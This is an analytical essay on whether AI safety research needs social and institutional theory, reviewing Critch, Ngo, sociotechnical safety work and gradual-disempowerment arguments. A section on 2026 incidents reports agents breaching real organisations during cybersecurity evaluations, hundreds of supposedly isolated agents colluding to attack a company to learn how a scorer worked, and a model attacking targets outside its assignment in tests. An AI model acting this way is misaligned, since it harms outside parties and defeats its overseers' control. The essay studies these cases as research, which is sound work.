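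The effect on accidents also depends on what the 200 extra systems replace. If they do work that nobody did before, all their accidents are additional. If they replace people who caused accidents at a rate of 1%, the total falls from three a year to 1.5. The total would stay the same if those people had a rate of 0.25%, because 200 of them would cause half an accident a year, which is the difference in the table. Engineers who work on self-driving cars use a similar comparison. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* explains that a "positive risk balance" means that an automated vehicle is no riskier than one with a human driver. However, the article calls net statistical safety too abstract, because it can overlook places where the risk is concentrated. If the new systems halved accidents overall but most of the remaining accidents happened near schools, parents would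 have good reason to object.

Finally, the table counts all accidents equally. If accidents are minor, the benefits of 200 more systems might easily outweigh an extra half an accident a year. If a single accident could be a catastrophe, the chance of having at least one matters more than the expected number. Assuming that the systems fail independently, that chance rises from about 63% to 78%. But copies of one model may well fail together. In the extreme case where they all fail or none do, the chance of any accident falls from 1% to 0.5%, but an accident would involve 300 failures instead of 100.

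Critch's 2020 essay contains a related calculation. If AI systems perform some operation a million times, each operation must be about 99.99994% safe for us to be just 55% sure that none of them leads to disaster. A method that looks excellent in a thousand trials could still fall far short of this.

We can't tell from these calculations how often safety research backfires, but they show what a researcher would have to find out, mostly about companies and customers.

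### Research that makes regulation possible

The 2020 essay also argues that technical work can help prevent extinction, or something as bad. Critch thought it would do this mainly through what he called governance demands, which are social and political pressures for AI to have certain effects or avoid others, such as a demand that it be fair. Researchers can *anticipate* a demand, work out how to *fulfil* it, and thereby *legitimise* it, that is, make it easier for everyone to see that it could reasonably become a law or a professional standard.

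A law might require housing agencies to tell applicants why a system ranked them low. If a reliable method of explanation is ten years away, the companies that sell these systems can say that compliance is impossible, and legislators may believe them. That claim is much harder to make once the method exists. Critch adds that researchers should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, since false claims of feasibility would damage trust in true ones.

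He gave each of ten research areas a score out of ten for how much it helps, and called the scores entirely subjective. Reliability in unfamiliar conditions and learning people's preferences each got 1, because companies need them to sell products and will pay for them anyway. Fairness got 6, partly because the public was already demanding it. Methods for making collective decisions got 7, and interpretability and accountability each got 8.

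Interpretability appears near the top of the list in 2020 and among the examples of possible harm in 2024. These placements are consistent if the effect of interpretability tools depends on who gets them. An inspector can use them to hold a developer to a standard, but the developer may just use them to build its next model faster. In that case, the score of 8 includes a guess about whether inspectors or developers will use the tools more.

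Commenters raised some good objections. One, who had worked for a medical equipment maker, pointed out that regulators already require such firms to document every step of development, and can keep a product off the market if the process isn't good enough. Governments could apply the same rules to AI companies without new technical research. The obstacle would then be a lack of political will, which another interpretability paper wouldn't remove. Another commenter observed that most demands take the form "make your system have property P", where P is a vague phrase in ordinary language. To meet them, engineers must teach a system what counts as P and make sure it still has P in new situations, which requires work in the two areas Critch had scored lowest.

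Another objection was that some demands for regulation are bad. An established company might ask for a rule that burdens its smaller competitors, and a researcher who made that rule workable would be helping the company. Critch agreed that researchers should focus on legitimate demands. But deciding which demands those are takes political theory as well as a forecast of what governments will ask for.

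### Three replies

Readers of the 2024 post also questioned its main argument. One said that the conclusion depends on what "alignment" means. If an obedient AI system helped its user destroy the world, Critch would count this against alignment research, but the commenter would say that alignment succeeded and things went wrong anyway. The commenter is right on Christiano's definition. But this is mostly a point about words, because the outcome is the same on both descriptions and someone choosing a career would want to know how likely it is.

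Redefining alignment research doesn't help much either. Another commenter proposed research on aligning AI with human flourishing, arguing that obedience, interpretability and truthfulness all leave the choice of goals to the user. Critch replied that flourishing is the value he most wants AI to serve, but that nobody can check whether a purely technical area promotes it without a model of how individuals, businesses and governments will use the results. If alignment research means research that makes people flourish, it always helps by definition, but researchers can no longer tell from a paper's technical content whether it qualifies.

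The second reply is better. Work can be helpful *in expectation* without being certain to help. The commenter who raised the matter of definitions thought that someone could sensibly work on obedience without worrying about its applications if she believed that failing to specify a machine's goals was a much larger danger than a machine obeying the wrong people. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI at 20% and from AI under bad control at 5%. Her work would cut the first by a tenth and raise the second by a tenth. The total risk then changes by

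−2 + 0.5 = −1.5 percentage points

so she should go ahead, even though her work makes one danger worse. This disposes of any suggestion that researchers should avoid a field merely because it isn't certain to help. (Critch doesn't say that they should.) But if the two risks were the other way round, the same work would add 1.5 points. She needs some view of how likely bad control is, and that is already a social model, though a crude one. The dispute is therefore about how detailed the model should be. A rough estimate is enough when one danger is four times as large as the other, and not when they are close.

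The third reply concerns value learning, in which an AI system investigates what people value and acts on what it finds. If human values were objective facts, fixed mainly by evolution and independent of culture, such a system might arrive at the same goals whoever started it, and social context would hardly matter. The commenter who suggested this called the assumptions strong and specific, and agreed that for most ideas in alignment the outcome might differ between North Korea and North America. Even under these assumptions, someone has to choose to run the system. A dictator with the method could have it learn only his own wishes, or keep an obedient machine instead. Social context might hardly matter once the system was running and nobody could redirect it, but who starts it, and whether they would give up the ability to redirect it, are social questions.

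One commenter warned that people might use the possibility of misuse as an excuse to do no alignment research. That excuse would be little comfort if powerful AI arrived and nobody had a good plan for aligning it. He expected optimists to do too much of the risky work and cautious people too little. If he is right, asking everyone to form their own social model could leave most of the work to the people with the most favourable models, including some whose models are mistaken.

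### Ngo's third wave

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked on governance at OpenAI, extends the question from a single researcher and her results to everyone who works on AI safety. *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025) is the text of a talk to members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Ngo divides the history of that movement and of AI safety into three waves. In the first, from roughly 2005 to 2013, people worked out the main ideas. In the second, they founded organisations and raised money. In the third, they affect the whole world through summits, government institutes and legislation.

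Ngo argues that the second wave rewarded people for seeking a few enormous successes. That makes sense for someone starting a company, because the worst likely outcome is that it fails. Someone who shapes regulation can do as much harm as good, so she also has to know whether her effect is positive. He imagines several ways to get this wrong. Limits on openly released models might slow down interpretability research. Central control over AI might make it easier for an AI system, or a few people, to take over. Badly designed rules might keep companies from using safety techniques.

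This argument is sound but incomplete, and it makes Critch's point more pressing. Other papers may compensate for a single paper that has the wrong effect, but a law that half the field campaigned for is harder to undo.

Ngo wants "sociopolitical thinking", meaning historically informed, first-principles thinking about the large forces that move societies. In his own attempt, he argues that technology greatly increases what exceptionally talented people can achieve and that bureaucracy is growing everywhere. People who worry about the first trend tend to see AI risk as anarchy, with small groups able to make biological weapons, and favour central control. Those who worry about the second see the risk as concentrated power and favour decentralisation.

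People who hold these two views can disagree about whether a piece of research is good, even if they agree about how well it works. Take a method that stops users from removing the safeguards in a model they have downloaded. Someone who fears anarchy would welcome it as protection against terrorists, while someone who fears concentrated power might object that it lets a company decide what people may do on their own computers. Ngo suggests combining control with checks and balances, as a constitution does.

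Listeners were less impressed by his examples. Ngo had said that the American economy grew much faster than Europe's over twenty years, and that the cause was basically regulation. Three days after Ngo posted the talk, a commenter called AGB pointed out that most of the gap was population growth. Between 2000 and 2022 the American economy grew by 55% and the European Union's by 35%, but the American population grew by about 20% and the European by about 5%. Adjusting for this gives

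1.55 / 1.20 × 1.05 ≈ 1.36

With Europe's population growth, in other words, the American economy would have grown by about 36%, almost the same as Europe's.

Ngo had also claimed that environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, though he asked listeners to discount his more provocative statements by about a fifth. Critics replied that fossil fuel companies had more to do with it and that the same movement had reduced air and water pollution. He conceded that "caused" needed a qualification. Others disputed his claim that the left wants control and the right wants decentralisation, arguing that much of the left's regulation aims to break up private power. One accused him of taking Elon Musk's stated commitment to decentralisation at face value. Ngo accepted that he should have separated a group's platform from his own inferences about what its members really want.

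These mistakes don't refute Ngo's main claim, since whether an effect is good or bad can matter even if he is wrong about Europe. But they do show a risk in his remedy, because a researcher who acts on a confident but mistaken social model could do more harm than one who knows they have no model. Ngo had warned the audience that he was far outside his expertise, and an economist or political scientist might have caught his errors beforehand. It is somewhat reassuring that AGB could check him using only public data and one line of arithmetic. However, claims about what a powerful person secretly wants are much harder to check, and a model of who will misuse AI may need many of them.

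### Can theory reduce the uncertainty?

Critch and Ngo both assume that better social thinking would help people understand the effects of their work. A commenter on Critch's post doubted this, writing that we lack good social models for any technology, "even retrospectively". If we can't identify the effects of earlier inventions in hindsight, we are unlikely to foresee the effects of a new alignment method.

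Participants in another online discussion disagreed about why people don't know whether past work on AI safety and governance did good or harm. One thought the main reason is that politics is chaotic, and that lacking the right concepts is secondary. Resolving the uncertainty, on this view, might take something like running many simulations of societies like ours. Another answered that everything looks chaotic until someone understands it. The planets seemed to wander arbitrarily until Kepler found the laws of their motion, and the easiest way to simulate something is to have a good theory of it first. The reply was that some things really are chaotic, and they agreed that it is unclear how much of politics is.

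The example of the planets supports theory less than it seems to. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, so a person can know the laws exactly and still be unable to predict far ahead. This is true even of the planets over tens of millions of years. Unlike a planet, a company may also change its plans when it learns of a forecast about its behaviour. But some predictions are still possible in chaotic systems. Anyone can predict that January in Boston will be colder than July, even though nobody can forecast the weather there for a particular day next year. A social theory might likewise fail to predict which company will lead in five years, yet correctly predict that companies will use reliability research to release products sooner. The deployment example mostly required this second kind of prediction.

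*Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the pessimistic side. It compares shaping history to poker, where a strong professional's edge over a competent player is about 5% of the money wagered and luck outweighs skill below roughly 100,000 hands. Humanity gets only one attempt at handling the arrival of powerful AI. The essay also cites Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored experts' predictions about world events for decades and found that they had real skill over short periods, but that their accuracy fell towards chance for events a few years away. During the Vietnam War, analysts working under the American defence secretary Robert McNamara tracked casualties and sorties, and these figures improved while the United States was losing. The essay concludes that people should distrust signs of progress and fund a wide range of projects, as venture investors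 do, including some that look unpromising.

Diversifying is good advice if the main uncertainty is which project will succeed, but it helps less with Ngo's problem. An investor in a failed company loses only the money she put in, while a failed attempt to regulate AI can leave the world worse off than if no one had tried. If people can't tell whether their projects do good or harm on average, spreading money over fifty of them makes an extreme result less likely without improving the average. Choosing a portfolio of projects that can't do much damage if they fail also takes some understanding of politics.

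One researcher lists possible ways that AI governance could develop, such as a race between companies with no international agreement, and gives each a probability and a level of risk instead of relying on a single forecast. He then judges whether each strategy would predictably help in each case or whether nobody could tell. A strategy that helps in nearly all of them is a good choice even for someone who has no idea which will happen. The method still needs theory to judge each case, but it relies less on theory than predicting the path of history does.

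Tetlock's results suggest a similar compromise. A researcher can probably make a decent guess about what her own company will do with a method in the next year, because she knows the managers and their deadlines. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can do much better than that over ten or twenty years. Kepler's success doesn't settle the question, because he had decades of observations of planets whose motions repeat.

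## Is safety a property of the system or of its setting?

Some scholars think a researcher can't show that a model is safe by studying the model alone. They take a *sociotechnical* view, which treats a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as one system, and they hold that safety is a property of the whole system. If they are right, even a researcher who doubts that anyone can forecast politics over ten years, and wants only to show that the model on her own computer is safe, has to look beyond the model. Critch worried about where research results end up, but these scholars question whether a model can be called "safe" at all.

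People tend to confuse two disagreements, one about whether the causes of harm lie in the model or in its surroundings, and the other about which harms count as safety problems. Someone can think that most accidents start in the organisation and still want "safety" to cover only death and injury.

### Accidents and organisations

The sociotechnical view is older than modern AI. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the engineering field of system safety, studied accidents in machines that depend on software. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* applies seven of her lessons to AI. One is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A reliable component does what its designers specified, but they may have specified the wrong thing. Leveson wrote in 2012 that nearly all serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather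 than coding errors.

Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the conditions around it are bad enough. A car that follows a lorry too closely is in a hazardous state even if the lorry never brakes. Designers can't control the lorry, but they can control the distance, so defining hazards this way focuses their attention on what they can fix. Some of what they can fix lies outside the machine. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at her phone. American investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers, and doing too little to counter the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Replacing only the driver would have left these problems in place, so the next driver might have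 been distracted too.

Dobbe also uses Leveson's account, in which controlling a process safely requires a goal that includes safety limits, a means of acting, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate picture of how the process works. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. They had the means to act, but they relied on information they should not have used, had no picture of what a false accusation does to a household, and had no safeguard to stop them. A more accurate system would have accused fewer innocent families, and a proper appeal could have helped the rest.

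These cases are a good argument against looking only at the model, but a weaker one for looking mainly at the organisation. Investigators of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 found that the design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods, but they also found a clearly technical fault: the car could not recognise a truck crossing its path. Hindsight can also exaggerate the organisation's role. An investigator who searches any large company after an accident will probably find poor supervision somewhere, and to learn how much it matters she would have to look at equally careless companies that had no accident.

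### The boxes and the vase

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, make a more general argument in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), where they compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would state what each party gets for every action in every circumstance. People can almost never write one, because they can't think of everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Designers of reward functions face similar limits, and no one yet knows how to turn some of what they care about into a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in the reward are routine and largely unavoidable.

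Their main example is a robot that moves boxes across a room. It learned the job in an empty room, and now a vase stands in its path. Suppose it earns one point per box and can move 60 boxes an hour by going straight through the vase, or 50 by going round it. It will break the vase. The designer notices and adds a penalty of 30 points for breaking it. On a one-hour job this works, because going straight now earns 60 − 30 = 30 points and going round earns 50. On an eight-hour shift it fails, because the robot pays the penalty only once:

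8 × 60 − 30 = 450, against 8 × 50 = 400

The designer can raise the penalty for damaging one obstacle, but tomorrow the obstacle may be a laptop, which that penalty doesn't cover. She also can't penalise every change to the room, since moving boxes changes it too.

Now suppose she hires a person on the same terms, with a payment for each box and no mention of vases. The worker walks round the vase. She knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed, and that a court could settle any argument about it. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. They also protect the worker, because an employer who locks her out can't complain that she failed to finish. Both sides can sign a short contract because they can predict how other people would fill its gaps.

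Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't suggest writing a community's norms into the robot, which they think would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to those same patients. They want the robot to predict whether people would judge an action wrong, and to count that against the action. In its simplest form the robot would maximise

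B − cp

where B is the number of boxes it moves, p is the probability that people would condemn what it did, and c is the weight it gives to that. Let c be 30. For an ordinary vase p might be 0.9, so on a one-hour job going straight scores 60 − 27 = 33 and the robot goes round. In the medical emergency p might be 0.1, so going straight scores 57 and the robot saves time. The same formula would also cover the laptop, which the designer never thought of.

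It would not fix the eight-hour shift, where breaking the ordinary vase still scores 453, against 400 for leaving it intact. The robot weighs disapproval against reward, just as Gabriel feared it would weigh a right. People who have absorbed a norm usually don't check partway through a shift whether breaking it has become worthwhile.

Unlike the systems of 2018, a current language model could give a decent estimate of p for most vases, though getting it to give that estimate enough weight is harder. Gabriel's objection to learning values from behaviour also applies here, because a machine that accurately learned the norms of a slaveholding town would return people who had escaped slavery.

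The comparison with contracts supports integration rather than theory first. Norms and courts lie outside the model, but engineers have to build the model's ability to interpret them. Economics can also help engineers choose rewards. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores leads them to neglect whatever the tests leave out, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, the designer of a self-driving car might reward speed less than she could, so that the car doesn't sacrifice courtesy toward other drivers, which is much harder to measure.

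### What a model can't see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the sociotechnical view most bluntly in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They consider phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm lies in the link, which the model writing the message has no access to. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in the filters that email services already run.

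Narayanan and Kapoor concede some exceptions. Sexual images of children are wrong whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to produce them in every context. They also limit their argument mainly to misuse, and expect it to apply less strongly to accidents and to models that exploit loopholes in their rewards. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, so people must choose case by case. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept much of it by allowing these exceptions.

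Their argument also depends on how people use the model. If someone asks an AI agent to write a phishing email, build the fake login page and collect the passwords, the agent has all the context it needs to refuse. A careful criminal could split the job across several accounts so that no single conversation looks suspicious. The company that runs the model might still notice the pattern across accounts, which someone examining only the model could not see.

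### Safe by whose standard?

People may disagree about whether a system is safe even when they fully know its setting. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) examines a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the software to compare members of Congress with a collection of arrest photographs and reported several false matches. People of colour made up 40% of the wrongly matched members, a disproportionate share. The ACLU concluded that the software was unsafe for police work. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a task, which produces more false matches.

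Amazon and the ACLU could both be right, since the customer sets the threshold. Dobbe and colleagues think Amazon judged the software by whether it did what the company had agreed with its customers, and the ACLU by whether the public was protected from it. Better accuracy would not have ended the argument, because some people object to the surveillance itself, and for them error-free software could be worse.

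Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, such as a woman's choice between a career abroad and caring for her father, neither option is better than the other, but they aren't equal either. No calculation will settle such a choice, so Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected to be able to object while developers design, train and deploy a system. This approach suits facial recognition well. It is less useful for the Tesla, because everyone agrees that a car should avoid hitting a truck.

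### Agents that left their tests

We can test the claim about causes against events in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Some of the break-ins happened as early as April. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during another cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

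| What went wrong | Where the cause lies |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured | Organisation |
| OpenAI's agents were not isolated as intended | Organisation |
| OpenAI traced the attack to its agents a week after it ended | Organisation |
| Agents attacked an outside company to learn about the scorer | Model, and the training that shaped it |
| Hundreds of agents joined in | Model, and the decision to run so many together |

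Leveson's conditions for control fit the OpenAI case rather well. The company's picture of the process was wrong because it believed the agents were isolated. It also monitored them poorly. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. Studying the model alone would have revealed neither problem.

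But an isolation failure does no damage if the agents stay with their task. The chance of a breach is the product of two chances:

P(breach) = P(gap) × P(attack, given a gap)

The first depends mostly on the organisation and the second mostly on the model. A British government test gives some idea of how much models differ. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The testers had switched off Astra's usual filters, so these rates don't describe the product customers use.

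For illustration, suppose that 10% of a company's test environments have a gap and that agents behave as they did in the simulation. The chance of a breach in each run is then about 2.9% with Astra and 0.6% with Sol. If the company reduces the gaps to 2%, Astra's figure also falls to about 0.6%. Having fewer gaps could therefore make up for a worse model, or the reverse. Anthropic addressed both factors. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

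### Dispositions, and systems that look for gaps

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, but whether it is safe depends on the shelf it sits on. Similarly, a tendency to attack outside targets belongs to a model even though it does harm only in some settings, and researchers can study that tendency without knowing which company will use the model. In the work on emergent misalignment, for example, the effect depended partly on the format of the training examples, but researchers can deal with this by testing in many settings, without a theory of institutions.

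The calculation about breaches also assumed that the number of gaps stays the same whichever model the company runs. That is doubtful for very capable systems, which may find gaps that a weaker model, or the company's own staff, would miss. A careful organisation that was safe with one model might then become unsafe with its successor, even if it changed nothing else.

Much of the sociotechnical literature leaves aside systems that search for weaknesses in the rules that govern them. Dobbe's cases are cars, aircraft and benefit systems, none of which does this. Dobbe and colleagues include existential risk in their survey of AI safety, but the case they work through is facial recognition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

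The gap is real, though social theorists may be better placed to fill it than this suggests. Banks have long had to guard against employees who know the controls and want to get round them, which is why one person often can't both request and approve a payment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider an AI system that expects people to rewrite its reward and withholds information to keep the old one. For decades, economists have studied employees with similar motives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that applying those results to powerful AI is speculative. An AI that could think faster than all the people auditing it would be a new problem for economists too.

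### Which harms count?

The harms discussed so far are mostly uncontroversial, such as deaths and break-ins. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson want the word "safety" to cover more. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), they argued that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers of advanced AI, and they counted threats to human rights, social justice and democracy among those dangers. They also noted that large companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that handled harms from existing products. According to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Lazar thinks the best hope of setting goals such as safety is to combine deep technical work with an equally strong understanding of incentives and power.

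Some safety engineers accept this view of causes but reject the wider list of harms. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) agree that judging an AI system's safety requires looking at its users and surroundings. But they object to counting systemic harms, such as discrimination across a society or the erosion of democratic norms, as safety problems. Safety engineers estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, then decide whether the risk is acceptable. Systemic harms develop slowly and depend on politics and culture, so engineers have no workable way to estimate either. They cite a journalist's comparison with the American workplace safety regulator, which would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination and layoffs. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that an international declaration on AI safety had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values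 under the sun".

Fearnley and colleagues would add only psychological harm, which Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 already includes alongside physical harm, and leave the rest to "ethical AI". This distinction is hard to apply in practice. In the Dutch scandal, the accused families' distress would count as a safety matter but the discrimination against them would not, yet an engineer could hardly prevent the distress without studying the discrimination. The point about measurement is stronger. No one can quantify the risk that a particular chatbot will weaken democracy, so an engineer who signed a certificate about it would be guessing.

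Harding and Kirk-Giannini, both philosophers, ask which definition of the field would serve people best. They set two tests, which are whether a definition explains what central projects in AI safety have in common, and whether using it would help reduce harm. They compare three candidates:

- *The Safety Conception*: a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI.
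- *The Catastrophic Conception*: the field is mainly or only about catastrophic harms from future systems.
- *The Engineering Conception*: the field is a branch of safety engineering and uses its methods.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the first conception. The Catastrophic Conception does not easily explain why research on how today's models work is central to the field, since that research applies to small harms as much as large ones. The Engineering Conception would leave out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power, along with proposals to license powerful models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think that narrow definitions exclude useful experts from policy discussions. They would like researchers who study bias and those who study catastrophe to share conferences, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

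One worry is that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first wherever it reduced harm most. But applying that rule means weighing a small chance of extinction against discrimination that is happening now, which the two camps already disagreed about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also assume that a broad field would choose its projects on merit. A real funding committee might divide the money by habit or in response to the most vocal applicants, and nobody has compared broad and narrow fields to see which prevents more harm.

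Their definition settles part of the dispute. Fearnley and colleagues ask what a safety engineer can assess, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask who belongs to a field of research. A broad field can include a narrow engineering specialism, as medicine includes surgery, so both could have what they want.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of safety doesn't settle the disagreement with Lazar and Nelson. It leaves out much work on power and legitimacy because that work isn't naturally about reducing harm. If a company took over a city's housing decisions without authority, and homeless people did better as a result, there might be no safety problem on this definition. Lazar and Nelson could object that the takeover damages democracy. The definition could be widened to include that damage, but it would then be difficult to name a political question about AI that was not also a question about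 safety.

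## Risks that remain when AI systems do what they are told

Even someone who counts only human extinction as a safety problem may have to study institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future, and perhaps die out, without any AI system rebelling or disobeying. If they are right, engineers could solve alignment in Christiano's sense and still leave much of the danger, because it would come from changes in economies and governments. Social theory would then be part of AI risk research.

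### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and governments give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly. People achieve this partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because institutions depend on them. A supermarket needs staff who turn up and customers with money, and a dictator needs soldiers who obey. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

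AI could weaken people's influence, even if nobody wants it to, by replacing nearly every kind of human work. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that lets faster and cheaper systems decide, and governments may likewise fear falling behind their rivals.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Most people have money to spend because they are paid for their work. If AI systems do that work, the money goes to whoever owns the systems, and businesses have less reason to make what everyone else needs. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have little say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, automated businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, even while the economy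 booms.

Rising wages would not rule this out. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. Roughly, as long as some tasks still need people, adding machines makes the work of the people doing them more valuable, but eventually too many workers compete for the few tasks left. The model illustrates a possibility and is not a forecast.

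Governments depend on people to pay taxes, provide security and carry out the law. A government funded by taxes from skilled workers has a reason to educate them and keep them cooperative. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and judges and officials can use their discretion when a rule would be cruel. If AI systems produced the wealth, provided security, and drafted and applied the laws, a government would have much less to lose by treating its citizens badly.

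The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideas have always needed people to hold them, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read most of what circulates could keep such a belief going without those communities. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their articles entered training data, and users could later get models from other companies to imitate it with a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, and companies corrected the problem by adjusting their products to suppress it.

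### When one institution rescues another

An obvious reply is that governments could tax the AI companies and distribute the money. The table shows an invented country that taxes all income at 25%. AI quadruples its economy, while wages fall from 60% to 5% of total income. For simplicity, the example assumes that citizens own no shares.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 400 |
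| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Tax revenue | 25 | 100 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Payments from the state to citizens | 0 | 60 |
| Citizens' income after tax | 45 | 75 |

The citizens are much richer, but they used to provide 60% of the government's money and now depend on the government for 80% of their own. A tax strike would once have crippled the state but would now barely affect it, while the state could ruin its citizens by stopping the payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because redistribution solves the economic problem by making people depend even more on a government that has less reason to listen to them.

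Citizens would still be worse off without redistribution, but they would also need some other hold over the government, such as shares in the companies or a constitution that the army will defend. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and building AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They also admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

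### Processes that don't depend on any one company

Critch had written about this competitive pressure four years earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and he catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to change that friend's.

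In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that helps managers, and those that automate fastest win. Automated firms in mining, construction and other industries begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that no longer needs people. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people understand that the companies don't serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. Critch reaches the same ending in a version where engineers are automated before managers, and in another where banks and regulators try to keep up but countries with strict rules fall behind or relax them.

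Critch concludes that giving every AI system a strong preference against human extinction would be good, but that people may also have to reduce the competitive pressure or find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, explained that it is more about the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or a captured regulator, than about what a particular firm may do.

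Critch wrote all three versions of the story, so their similar endings are not evidence that the process is robust. He mentions research finding that competition sometimes pushes safety standards up or towards the middle, depending on the industry. The story also isn't a pure case of obedient AI, because the companies' real objectives are whatever their training happened to produce, which makes them misaligned by Christiano's definition. If the systems were trying to do what shareholders wanted, the shareholders could tell them to stop.

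If a company's shareholders told its AI system to stop depleting a water supply, the company might lose business to competitors that continued. Shareholders may also be content while people who own no shares run out of water. Obedient systems could therefore still cause this harm if ownership is narrow or if each owner is afraid to stop alone. Economists have long studied both problems in fisheries and polluting industries, and have found that agreements and laws sometimes work.

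### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that an existential catastrophe need not be a single event. She contrasts decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually class these smaller harms as ethical or social problems. In her scenario, manipulation, weakened security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations together leave a society so fragile that a shock it would once have survived destroys it.

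In *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, the economy and the state might run very smoothly while people lose control of them. Kasirzadeh's argument connects two groups of researchers who often work apart. If she is right, someone who studies how chatbots affect trust in the news may be working on extinction risk without intending to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread across many agents. It concludes that much of managing the risk would consist of overseeing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

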